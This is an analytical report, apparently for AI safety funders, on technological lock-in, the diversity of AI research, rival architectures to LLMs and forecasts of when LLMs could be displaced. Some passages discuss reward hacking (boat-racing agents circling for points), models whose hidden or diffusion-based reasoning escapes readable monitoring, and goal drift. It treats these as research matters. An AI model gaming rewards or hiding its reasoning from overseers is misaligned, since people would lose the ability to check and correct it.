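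Users' habits tie AI companies to a particular design much less than typists' habits tied typewriter makers to QWERTY. Chatbot users don't need to know whether the chatbot contains a transformer, and a company can replace the model behind the same website overnight. Engineers would have to do the relearning. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a single user who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. In the model, switching to a better technology destroys some of the user's expertise, and a bigger technological leap destroys more. The prospect of a temporary drop in productivity can stop the user from ever switching. Engineers would lose little expertise by moving from transformers to Mamba, but far more by giving up gradient descent.

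Lock-in in AI therefore seems strongest against designs that run poorly on existing chips but still need a lot of computing power. It is much weaker against a new architecture built for GPUs or a new way of training the current one. The money invested in data centres gives safety funders little reason to expect current designs to last, because the most likely rivals could use the same data centres.

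### Why rivals get too little research

Even if a rival design could use all the same chips, somebody would have to develop it first. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that profit-seeking researchers will do too little work on alternatives. His example is the electric car. For decades almost all vehicle research went into petrol engines, although many people expected a large market for alternatives one day. An inventor who improved electric cars early would have sold few at first, and by the time the market grew, somebody else would have had a better version.

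A simple two-period model makes the argument precise. A scientist divides one unit of time between the leading technology and a rival. Both technologies start with a quality of 1, and a success in either raises its quality to 1.5. The leading technology is on sale in the first period, and there is a 0.5 chance that the rival replaces it in the second. Before the second period, there is also a 0.8 chance that another scientist improves on any success, raising the technology's quality to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The first scientist then earns nothing more from their own success.

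A success on the leading technology earns the scientist 1.5 in the first period. It earns another 1.5 in the second period only if no switch happens and nobody improves on it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Its expected value is 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.65. A success on the rival earns nothing in the first period and has the same 0.1 chance of earning 1.5 in the second, so its expected value is 0.15.

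Suppose the probability of success is the square root of the time spent. The best division of time is then in proportion to the squares of these values, and the rival gets

0.15² / (1.65² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.8% of the scientist's time.

A planner who cares about society as a whole also counts the later scientist's product. For each technology there is a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance that it is in use in the second period with the improvement, which adds 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 to the value of the original success. A success on the leading technology is now worth 2.55 and one on the rival 1.05. The planner gives the rival

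1.05² / (2.55² + 1.05²) ≈ 14.5% of the time.

The planner still favours the leading technology, which is useful immediately as well as later. But moving time to the rival raises the chance of improving it from 9% to 38%, while the chance of improving the leading technology falls surprisingly little, from 99.6% to 92.5%.

The whole gap between the scientist and the planner comes from the chance that someone else improves on the work, as the same calculation shows for other values of it:

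| Chance of being improved upon | Scientist's share for the rival | Planner's share for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 15.5% |

AI improves so quickly that its developers are probably near the bottom of this table. An LLM improvement can earn money within months, but an improvement to an unfashionable architecture may be obsolete before anyone sells a product based on it.

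The 14.5% depends on the invented numbers, so it isn't a target for AI research. It also depends on the assumption that nobody can improve a technology in the second period unless the first scientist succeeded with it. If latecomers could start from scratch and catch up quickly, early work on the rival would be worth less. A planner who cared only about the second period would split the time evenly, because each technology would then have the same chance of being in use.

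Acemoglu argues that differences among researchers are a partial remedy. Some are better suited to the rival, some enjoy working on it, and some are more confident that the switch will come. Confidence alone does little in the two-period model. A scientist who put the chance of a switch at 90% would still give the rival only 3% of their time, because somebody else would probably collect the reward. But if one researcher in ten worked on the rival full-time out of conviction and the rest chose projects for the expected profit, the rival would get about 10.7% of all research time. In Acemoglu's fuller model, a moderate increase in the diversity of researchers raises growth, though it doesn't restore the best allocation. An extreme increase could send almost half of them to the rivals, which would not necessarily help.

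In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012), the economist Samuel Kortum accepted the main conclusion but doubted part of the explanation. He built a simpler version of the model in which the rival technology is easier to improve because fewer people have worked on it. The market divides its research between the two technologies, while the planner puts everything into the rival if a switch is likely enough and the future matters enough. In both versions, a free market does too little research on the rival, but the versions differ on whether the ideal is a mixture.

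Kortum also questioned whether fear of competition keeps researchers away from a rival design. In Acemoglu's model, more people working on batteries would make battery research less attractive, since each invention would soon be out of date. Kortum suspected that more people would make it more attractive, at least up to a point, because researchers learn from one another and need advances in related technologies. The electric car may have lacked a critical mass of battery researchers. For a funder, a few small grants to neglected routes are good value if returns diminish from the start, but if a field needs a critical mass, those grants may achieve almost nothing until there are enough of them.

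### Evidence from AI papers

Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of such a narrowing in AI research. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review. About 89,000 were in four categories devoted to AI and machine learning, and the researchers used the vocabulary of those papers to find AI work in other fields. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to appear together into topics. After removing uninformative topics, they had 557 left and could estimate how much of each paper was about each one.

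They measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, is high when papers are spread evenly over many topics. The second, Weitzman's measure, adds up how different the topics are and ignores how many papers each has. The third, the Rao–Stirling measure, combines the two, so it is high when a lot of research is spread over very different topics. If the split between papers on neural networks and papers on symbolic logic went from even to 99 to 1, balance and Rao–Stirling would fall sharply, but Weitzman's measure would stay the same because some logic papers would remain. Weitzman's measure therefore shows whether alternatives survive at all, while the other two show whether many people are working on them.

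Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure followed a smoother path and levelled off earlier in most versions. The researchers repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different topic algorithm, and an equal number of papers from each year. The general pattern remained, though some versions showed a decline. The field also grew so much that 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018, so the number of people working on an unfashionable topic may have risen even where its share fell.

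Companies were involved in AI papers about ten times as often as in the other papers, and their AI research was narrower. When Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company involvement, the company papers were less diverse on all three measures. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, online advertising and the hardware for deep learning, and did less work on symbolic methods, health and ethics. They were also more likely to write about code and code-sharing sites, which may mean they release more software for others to build on. If so, they make their preferred methods easier for everybody else to use.

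The gap is less clear among individual organisations. The researchers compared 188 of the most active ones from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies scored lower on two measures of diversity, balance and Rao–Stirling, in all twelve versions of the analysis, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only three. Results on Weitzman's measure were mixed. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so a funder who wanted unusual ideas could not count on finding them at the most famous universities.

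This evidence has two weaknesses. It measures the diversity of topics rather than designs, so papers that apply the same neural network to medicine, law and robotics count as diverse although they all depend on one route. The stagnation may therefore understate how far the field had converged on deep learning. The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money and talent to LLMs. Silva's count of papers is newer, but it covers only safety research.

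### Whether safety research has the same problem

The scientist in Acemoglu's model neglects the rival design because someone else will take the profit. A charitable foundation that pays for early safety work on a rival design still gets what it wanted if another group improves on that work, so it can value the work as the planner does. However, many safety researchers work for companies, which gain from making their own models safer but gain little from research on a design that a competitor may build.

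Foundation-funded researchers must also consider their careers. A paper on the latest LLM finds readers at once, while one on a hypothetical system may find few until that system exists. Academic credit does last longer than profit, because people keep citing pioneers after improving on their results. If Acemoglu's scientist kept half of the reward after being overtaken, the rival's share would rise from 0.8% to about 5%, still well short of the planner's 14.5%.

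Arthur's increasing returns apply even more directly. Someone starting in LLM interpretability today finds models to download, software for examining them, earlier results to build on and colleagues who can review the work. Each new paper adds to these resources. Someone who wants to make brain-like AI safe has hardly any of them, and no finished system to test. An experienced LLM researcher who switched would also lose expertise, like the user in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model.

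But some of this concentration is reasonable, because researchers can test their ideas on LLMs today. The extra value that comes only from having more tools and colleagues for LLM work is doubtful, because much of it could disappear if another design won.

Scientists may also choose a topic partly because their colleagues have chosen it. Brock and Durlauf modeled this conformity in *A formal model of theory choice in science* and found that its effect on scientific progress is more complex than critics of science had suggested. Conformity could matter more in AI safety than in fields where an experiment can settle an argument, because no experiment today can show which route will produce the first dangerous system.

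Funders can get locked in too. A foundation that mostly supports LLM work will see mostly LLM results and get better at judging LLM proposals, but it will learn little about whether a grant on another route would have succeeded. Cowan's planner gets stuck in this way, and it can happen to a careful, well-meaning foundation. A few disappointing early grants could put a foundation off a neglected route for years, especially if the route needed a critical mass of people before anyone could make progress.

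Unusually many safety researchers choose their work for reasons other than money. Acemoglu saw such researchers as a partial remedy for the neglect of rival designs, and Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, is an example. But they choose routes according to their own beliefs, so some routes may attract none of them. Where a route already has researchers who believe in it, paying them to continue is probably cheaper than persuading LLM specialists to move, because the specialists would have to give up their expertise in the leading design.

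## The competing routes to advanced AI in late 2026

Some rivals to today's LLMs already have money, staff and working models. Those most like LLMs change only a few parts of the transformer. Those least like them would do without human text, or would copy a brain instead of training a network. For each rival, a funder needs to know how close it is to competing with LLMs, and which helpful features of LLMs would disappear if it replaced them.

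### The leading route

In late 2026 the leading developers still build LLMs by pretraining them and then applying reinforcement learning. Practice on tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems, accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from the AI news site Transformer. Most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

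The finished model writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes at great length. It can also write a request to use a tool, such as a search engine. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. No other route has comparable funding. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

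Three features of this route help safety researchers. Much of the reasoning is in words, so a person or another program can read it, although a model may leave things out. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so the public uses the same model that the developer tested. Because training starts with human writing, the model picks up roughly ordinary human values along with the facts. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that this gives developers a good starting point for making a model honest and harmless.

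### Near rivals

A hybrid replaces attention in many of a transformer's layers with a mechanism that needs less compute, often linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory much as Mamba does. Most hybrids keep the original full attention in a few layers because it is better at retrieving an exact detail from far back in a long text.

Hybrids are already close to the frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one with 2.8 trillion weights in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall in the company's own tests. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts linear attention in 69 of the model's 93 layers, so only about a quarter have to keep the whole text available.

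The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October on a broad index of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at the time, at 58, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 53. By early December, the best closed models, whose weights are private, led it by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

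These scores can't show whether linear attention itself helps or hurts. Developers of closed models rarely publish their architectures, so the leading models may be hybrids too. Moonshot AI says that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but it attributes the gain to several changes combined, including better data. Other large companies have made similar choices. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the models that keep full attention in only a minority of layers.

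A hybrid still reasons in words, keeps its weights fixed and learns from human text, but its internals differ from a transformer's in ways that matter for safety. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compared matched models trained on the same data, ranging from all full attention to all linear. In a transformer, the words that attract the most attention tend to be the ones that produce unusually large activity inside the network. In the hybrids this match was less consistent, and the word with the largest activity changed more often from layer to layer. An interpretability tool that relies on the transformer's pattern could therefore give misleading results on a hybrid.

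Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. A text diffusion model starts with a block of masked or random tokens and improves the whole block over several rounds. Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, works on 256 tokens at once. Thakoor (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, reports an average of about 20 finished tokens per pass through the network, so a block takes about 13 passes instead of 256. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, report a speedup of up to four times.

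DiffusionGemma can be compared unusually directly with a transformer that writes in order, because Google made it by retraining a Gemma 4 model of the same size. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* shows how much accuracy the model trades for speed. DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% on a mathematics competition, where Gemma 4 scored 88.3%, and 73.2% on graduate-level science questions, where Gemma 4 scored 82.3%. It scored higher than Gemma 4 on one difficult test of expert knowledge, by 11.0% to 8.7%, but only when neither model could use a search engine.

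The start-up Inception, which sells a diffusion model called Mercury 2, raised $50 million from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. But ordinary LLMs may be able to gain the main advantage of diffusion, which is speed. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, an LLM with a small set of extra weights that propose several tokens at once. These weights make the model up to three times as fast with no loss of quality. An Uno model with 8 billion weights beat both Mercury 2 and DiffusionGemma on every test of tool use, coding and long-text reasoning in the paper. Its win over the larger DiffusionGemma is less impressive than it looks, because DiffusionGemma uses only 3.8 billion of its roughly 25 billion weights at a time.

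Diffusion models can still write out their reasoning, and DiffusionGemma does. Within a block, however, a later sentence may settle before an earlier one, so the model could reach its conclusion first and fill in the reasons afterwards. A reader of the finished text would not know. Another type of diffusion model refines lists of numbers that stand for words, which makes its intermediate drafts unreadable as well. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presents Sigma as the first large model of this type. At sizes of 3 and 8 billion weights, Sigma performs about as well as comparable models that work on the words themselves.

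Models that reason in hidden states write down little or none of their reasoning. They pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before answering. The best-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model from the start-up Sapient, in which one part plans slowly while another carries out quick steps. The mid-2025 forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* recounts Sapient's claim that the model achieved leading results on ARC-AGI puzzles with 27 million weights and 1,000 training examples. The post roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3-mini, which ranked next, is thousands of times larger.

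Readers of the post doubted that the comparison was fair. One who had gone through the code thought that the training had probably included the evaluation puzzles. Another pointed out that AlphaZero mastered Go with a similar number of weights, so a small network's success at one task doesn't show that its design is better in general. No one had shown that the model could handle language, either. Other researchers have built language models that do some of their reasoning in hidden states, including Meta's Coconut (2024) and a model with 3.5 billion weights by Geiping and colleagues (2025), but these are far smaller than the leading LLMs. A developer could also add a loop for hidden-state reasoning to an existing transformer. Of all the near rivals, hidden-state reasoning would hinder safety researchers the most, because it would remove the written reasoning that they now read.

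### Systems that keep learning, and world models

An LLM can use what it reads during a conversation, but its weights don't change. Developers who want a model to know something new usually have to train it again. A continually learning system would adjust itself as it worked. One method, test-time training, puts a small network inside the model and trains it on input as it arrives, so that the small network's weights store what the model has read.

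Some hybrids already do something similar on a small scale. Kimi's linear attention uses the "delta rule", which changes the memory in proportion to its error. Suppose that the memory returns 3 for some cue, the new text calls for 5, and the correction rate is 0.5. The stored value then becomes

3 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 4.

Training corrects an LLM's weights in similar small steps. Kimi starts each new conversation with an empty memory, but a continually learning system would keep the changes from earlier conversations.

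When an AI system learns something new, it tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. LLM developers reduce it by shuffling their training data, but a system that learns from events as they happen cannot do this. Richard Sutton's new laboratory is working on AI that learns in real time. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* cites results for this family of methods, but they come from puzzles and long videos, so they don't show that such a system could compete with a leading LLM.

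For safety, the main difference is that the system changes after the developer has tested it. Two copies of the same model could become quite different after a year with different customers. But the post suggests that if a model could learn from only as much experience as a human gets, developers might teach it good behaviour through long interaction, somewhat as parents raise a child.

World models learn how an environment works. The term covers two rather different products. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs builds models that generate scenes a person can look at or move through. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), said on a podcast that a world model lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as O'Brien reports.

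LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how that list will change after an action. It never has to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as flickering light. To plan, the system makes an embedding of the goal, imagines several sequences of actions, and looks for the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. For example, suppose the goal is (4, 1), plan A should lead to (3, 1) and plan B to (1, 3). The squared distances are

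- (4 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 1 for plan A
- (4 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 13 for plan B.

The system chooses plan A. Real embeddings are much longer lists, and the system improves its plans step by step instead of choosing between two. After carrying out the first few actions, it takes a new observation and plans again.

Small errors add up when a plan has many steps. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by stacking several world models, each with steps twice as long as those of the one below. A journey of 32 short steps takes 8 steps at the third level. The top level makes a rough plan, and each lower level works out how to reach the next point on it. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computing power for planning. A similar stack in which every level shared one set of embeddings succeeded only a little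 over half as often. But a fourth level lowered the success rate in the maze to about 63%, and on a block-pushing task even three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train them.

These figures compare one JEPA with another, so they don't show how a JEPA would do against an LLM. Meta's V-JEPA 2 has made the most progress outside simulation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that after training on over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control a robot arm that had supplied none of its data. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, examined recent claims that a world model had beaten an LLM. In one case, a JEPA with 109 million parameters did better than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but the JEPA's creators had devised the measure, and Qwen2.5 wasn't a frontier model.

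World models are held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of money. AMI raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). World Labs raised $1 billion, and another start-up, Odyssey, raised $310 million. Odyssey's chief executive told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to an OpenAI model from 2019. To improve, they need far more data, preferably first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much harder to get than text.

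A JEPA's plans consist of embeddings, so nobody can read them directly. But its designers specify the goal separately, which makes the goal easier to find than any goal an LLM may have picked up in training. Discarding detail could also be a problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the higher levels lost track of a second moving object that sometimes jumped to a random place. This makes sense for prediction, because nobody could know where the object would be. But people in a warehouse also move unpredictably, and if the higher levels lose track of them, the high-level plan can't allow for them, even if the lower levels still can.

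### Far from today's LLMs

Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build agents that learn by reinforcement learning alone. The company has no product yet, and the best evidence for its approach is still AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program Stockfish. Unlike most jobs outside games, chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself.

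Such an agent's goals would all come from its rewards. Transformer recounts an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agents drove in circles to collect points and ignored the finish line. LLMs also cheat when developers train them with rewards, but they start with a good deal of knowledge about what people would have wanted. Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by building LLMs first.

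Steven Byrnes bases his idea of brain-like AI on the theory that the cortex learns about the world more or less from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. An AI of this kind would need a learning algorithm as good as the cortex's, and its designers would have to choose its drives. Nobody has shown such a system that is comparable to an LLM, so the case for this route rests mainly on the fact that human brains work. The drives matter most for safety, because a badly chosen set could produce a capable agent with no concern for people.

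Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Yuan Cao, a co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, argues that an LLM can only recombine what it has stored, and that inventing something truly new requires a set of concepts that can grow after training. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026. When asked to design a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, its platform proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and thought its designs looked similar. Better evidence for the neurosymbolic approach comes from the puzzle contest in which the AlexNot program worked with a neural network. People can inspect the symbolic part of such a system step by step, but if a network supplies the concepts, they may not know what a symbol stands for.

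In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate its cells and connections on a computer, so they wouldn't have to design a mind. In 2024 an international team published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many, and researchers can't tell from a wiring map alone how each cell behaves. An accurate emulation would have the values of the person scanned, but its owner could copy it and perhaps run it much faster than a living brain.

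### Whether the routes will stay separate

Many of these systems already mix routes. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to turn a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing attention in some of its layers and then training it further to recover lost ability. Choosing the layers is a large part of the work, since a 24-layer model that keeps full attention in six of them has 134,596 possible arrangements. Google turned Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma using less than 10% of Gemma 4's original training data, and the new model can still write one token at a time with only slightly worse results.

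More distant routes use transformers too. H-JEPA's lowest level uses one transformer to encode images and another to predict the future. World Labs' newest world model combines a transformer with diffusion and accepts text as well as images, according to the company's *Atlas* (2026). *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) pairs a JEPA with symbolic planning. On this evidence, the transformer may remain as one component among several rather than being replaced by a single successor.

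Blending makes it harder to give each route a probability. A funder who put LLMs at 70% and world models at 20% would have to decide where to count an LLM that plans with a world model. It may be more useful to ask how likely the first dangerous system is to reason in words, to keep fixed weights after release, and to have learned from human text. If each had an 80% chance and the three were independent, all of them would hold in only

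0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of cases.

The three features probably aren't independent, since a developer who gave up human text might well give up reasoning in words too. That would somewhat raise the chance that a system has all three. Still, safety work that needs all three features is less likely to apply than work that needs only one.

A system's behaviour can also change suddenly even when its parts are replaced gradually. A developer who swaps one attention layer for another wants the same performance at lower cost, and can check for it. But a new way of learning is attractive because it would let the system do things the old one couldn't. One reader of the 2025 forum post made a similar distinction, expecting designs such as Mamba to match transformers at lower cost but seeing at least some chance of a sudden jump from designs such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. A company could also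 switch on continual learning in an existing LLM with a single update that hardly changed the architecture, and the company's earlier safety tests would immediately start to go out of date.

| Route | Distance from LLMs | Evidence that it can compete | Main difference for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | Very near | Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leading model at launch | Internal activity follows different patterns |
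| Text diffusion | Near | Faster than its Gemma 4 twin, but about 5 to 20 points worse on most tests | Conclusions may settle before the reasons for them |
| Reasoning in hidden states | Near, if added to a transformer | Strong but disputed puzzle results, and language results from small models | Little or no written reasoning to read |
| Continual learning | Middle | Results on puzzles and long videos, none at the frontier | The system changes after testing |
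| World models (JEPA) | Middle | Good results in robotics and simulated mazes, no clear win over a frontier LLM | Plans are unreadable, but the goal is explicit |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Far | Superhuman at board games, no general system yet | No grounding in human text, so goals depend on rewards |
| Brain-like AI | Far | The human brain, but no comparable AI system | Behaviour depends on the drives that designers choose |
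| Neurosymbolic systems | Far, though some include an LLM | Useful on reasoning puzzles, little evidence elsewhere | People can read the symbolic part |
| Whole brain emulation | Farthest | A wiring map of a fly's brain | Values come from the person scanned |

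## How soon the leading design could be displaced

A rival route matters to a safety funder mainly if it overtakes LLMs before dangerous AI arrives. Nobody can predict with much confidence when either event will happen. Forecasters have tried several methods, which fail in different ways.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable "for the foreseeable future". They find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that developers could put in place at any time, which means the measures have to fit the systems developers already build.

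Under their definition of the paradigm, developers scale up computing power and data, use learning and search to turn these into abilities, and invent algorithms that do this more efficiently. The definition also includes the tools and agent software that developers build around a model.

Shah and colleagues say the assumption could fail if progress within the paradigm stalls before AI becomes dangerous, or if a new paradigm replaces it. As evidence against a stall, they point out that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. They also cite a study which found that there would be enough electricity, chips and data in 2030 for a training run using 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's.

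Against the second, they argue that the current paradigm has a first-mover advantage in both capital and skills. (The advantage in skills may be the stronger point, since most of the capital would also be useful to the most likely rivals.) They also expect companies to have little reason to fund rival paradigms while the current one keeps working, because research on an unproven paradigm is riskier and takes longer to pay off. They knew of no alternative, mature or not, that came close to competing. They concede that rising costs could push companies to look for something cheaper, and that the argument as a whole isn't decisive.

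If progress stalled, much of DeepMind's safety research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also disappear. If a new paradigm took over, many of the company's plans would no longer apply, and it would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach.

Fewer developments would count as that second failure than it might seem, because the definition of the current paradigm is so broad. As examples of a real alternative, Shah and colleagues give systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains. Mamba, text diffusion, continual learning and LeCun's world models all rely on learning at scale, so they fall inside the current paradigm. So does David Silver's plan to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning, since the paper gives his own Go program as an example of the paradigm. Byrnes's brain-like AI probably counts too, although a system that ran on one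 gaming chip would not fit the emphasis on scale well. DeepMind's assumption could therefore hold for decades even if another design displaced LLMs, so a funder can't use it as evidence that LLMs will remain the leading design.

DeepMind's safety plan also covers less than the paradigm it assumes will continue. It sets aside "goal drift", in which a model that learns powerfully while running ends up with different goals from those it had after training. One reason is that current architectures seem too weak at long sequences of reasoning for this to happen without significant architectural innovation. Continual learning, or a loop that lets a model reason in hidden states, might be that innovation. The paradigm would then continue as the plan assumes, but the plan would not cover goal drift.

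### Estimating from age alone

Scott Alexander's forecast uses almost no information about AI. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb named after a New York delicatessen where comedians gossiped about how long shows would run. If something has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* more is

a / (a + t).

Suppose that 2026 is a random point in the period when LLMs are the leading design. LLMs are about nine years old. They will lead for at least three more years if the nine years so far are no more than 9/12 of that period. The chance of that is 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that they are replaced within three years. The chance of replacement reaches 50% after nine more years, so that is the median. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the reasoning with someone who knows nothing about geysers, who should expect a long wait at one that last erupted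 100,000 years ago and a short wait at one that erupted ten minutes ago.

The answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists several landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, and each gives a different forecast:

| Event that starts the clock | Age in 2026 | Chance of a comparable shift within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 16% |
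| Transformer and LLM (2017) | 9 years | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 43% |
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 60% |

Some of this spread is reasonable, because a change as deep as the arrival of deep learning should be rarer than a new way of getting models to reason. But a forecast of when LLMs will be displaced could reasonably start from 2017, when the architecture appeared, or from 2022, when the product did, and the two results differ by nearly a factor of two.

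The list is also a weak record of displacement because most of its entries displaced nothing. The transformer is a form of deep learning, chatbots are built on transformers, and written reasoning is something chatbots do. The clearest case of one design displacing another is when the transformer replaced the recurrent networks previously used for language. One clear case gives a forecaster little basis for estimating how often displacement happens.

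Lindy's law doesn't require LLMs to become sturdier with age, though. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the pattern also arises when the yearly risk of ending is constant, as long as nobody knows what that risk is. Suppose that the yearly chance of a shift is either 5% or 30%, and that both seemed equally likely in 2017. LLMs would survive nine years 63% of the time in the first case and only 4% of the time in the second. Their survival therefore makes the 5% figure about 94% likely, and the estimated chance of a shift in the next year falls from 17.5% to 6.5%. Nothing about LLMs has changed in this example except what people know about them. (If every possible rate seems equally likely at the start, the result is exactly Alexander's formula.)

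The law works less well when people know something about how long a thing is likely to last. The physicist Richard Gott proposed the same formula, and *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that it ignores known time scales. Using the formula amounts to assuming that the yearly risk of ending is one divided by the age, which for LLMs is 11% now and would be half that in 2035. Human lifetimes don't follow this pattern, since the risk of death is low for decades and then climbs.

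LLMs may not follow this pattern either, since Alexander expects companies to leave new paradigms alone while scaling works. Once it stopped working, companies would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had until one worked. The risk of displacement would then be low while scaling lasted and very high immediately afterwards. For a safety funder this is worse than a steady 11% a year, because the low-risk period gives no warning and the high-risk period is short. Alexander also thinks Lindy's law predicts displacement too late, since the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI systems are starting to help them.

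### How optical lithography outlived its forecasts

Precise, well-argued predictions that a technology is near its limit can be wrong for decades. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. In 1977, experts began confidently predicting that visible and ultraviolet light would soon reach their limit and that machines using X-rays or electron beams would take over. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, explains why they were wrong.

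The experts started from a sound formula. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and *k* depends on things like the resist. They believed that *k* was about 1, that the numerical aperture could not go much above 0.167, and that the shortest usable wavelength was about 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The limit was therefore 1 × 0.24 / 0.167 ≈ 1.44 micrometres.

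All the errors were in the inputs. A larger lens gives a finer image but keeps it sharp over a smaller depth, and chipmakers at the time wanted a depth three times the size of the smallest feature, which limited the numerical aperture to about 0.17. They later learned to manage with a depth equal to the feature size, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Nikon and Canon designed lenses previously thought impossible, and better resists and process control reduced *k* to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With both the aperture and *k* at 0.5, the limit becomes 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original figure.

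Each improvement in the leading design also raised the standard its rivals had to meet. The first X-ray machines were meant to produce features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by the time Henderson wrote, they had to produce features of about 0.1 micrometres. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on them.

When Henderson's paper appeared, experts now put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to lose its lead within three or four years. They were wrong again. According to the trade site SemiWiki, optical methods lasted until the 14-nanometre generation of chips. Pease, who worked on the rival methods, concluded that a newcomer has to be ten times better than an established technology to displace it. Extreme ultraviolet light took over the finest layers of the most advanced chips around 2019, some forty years after the first predictions, and people can still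 argue about whether it replaced optical lithography or extended it once more.

People make similar arguments about transformers. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites several papers proving that some of the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that engineering can't remove. Like the lithographers' formula, these proofs may be correct but a poor guide to what the whole system can do. For example, a transformer can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in one pass through its layers, so developers let the model write down intermediate results and read them back. Hybrids likewise keep attention but reduce the computing resources it needs.

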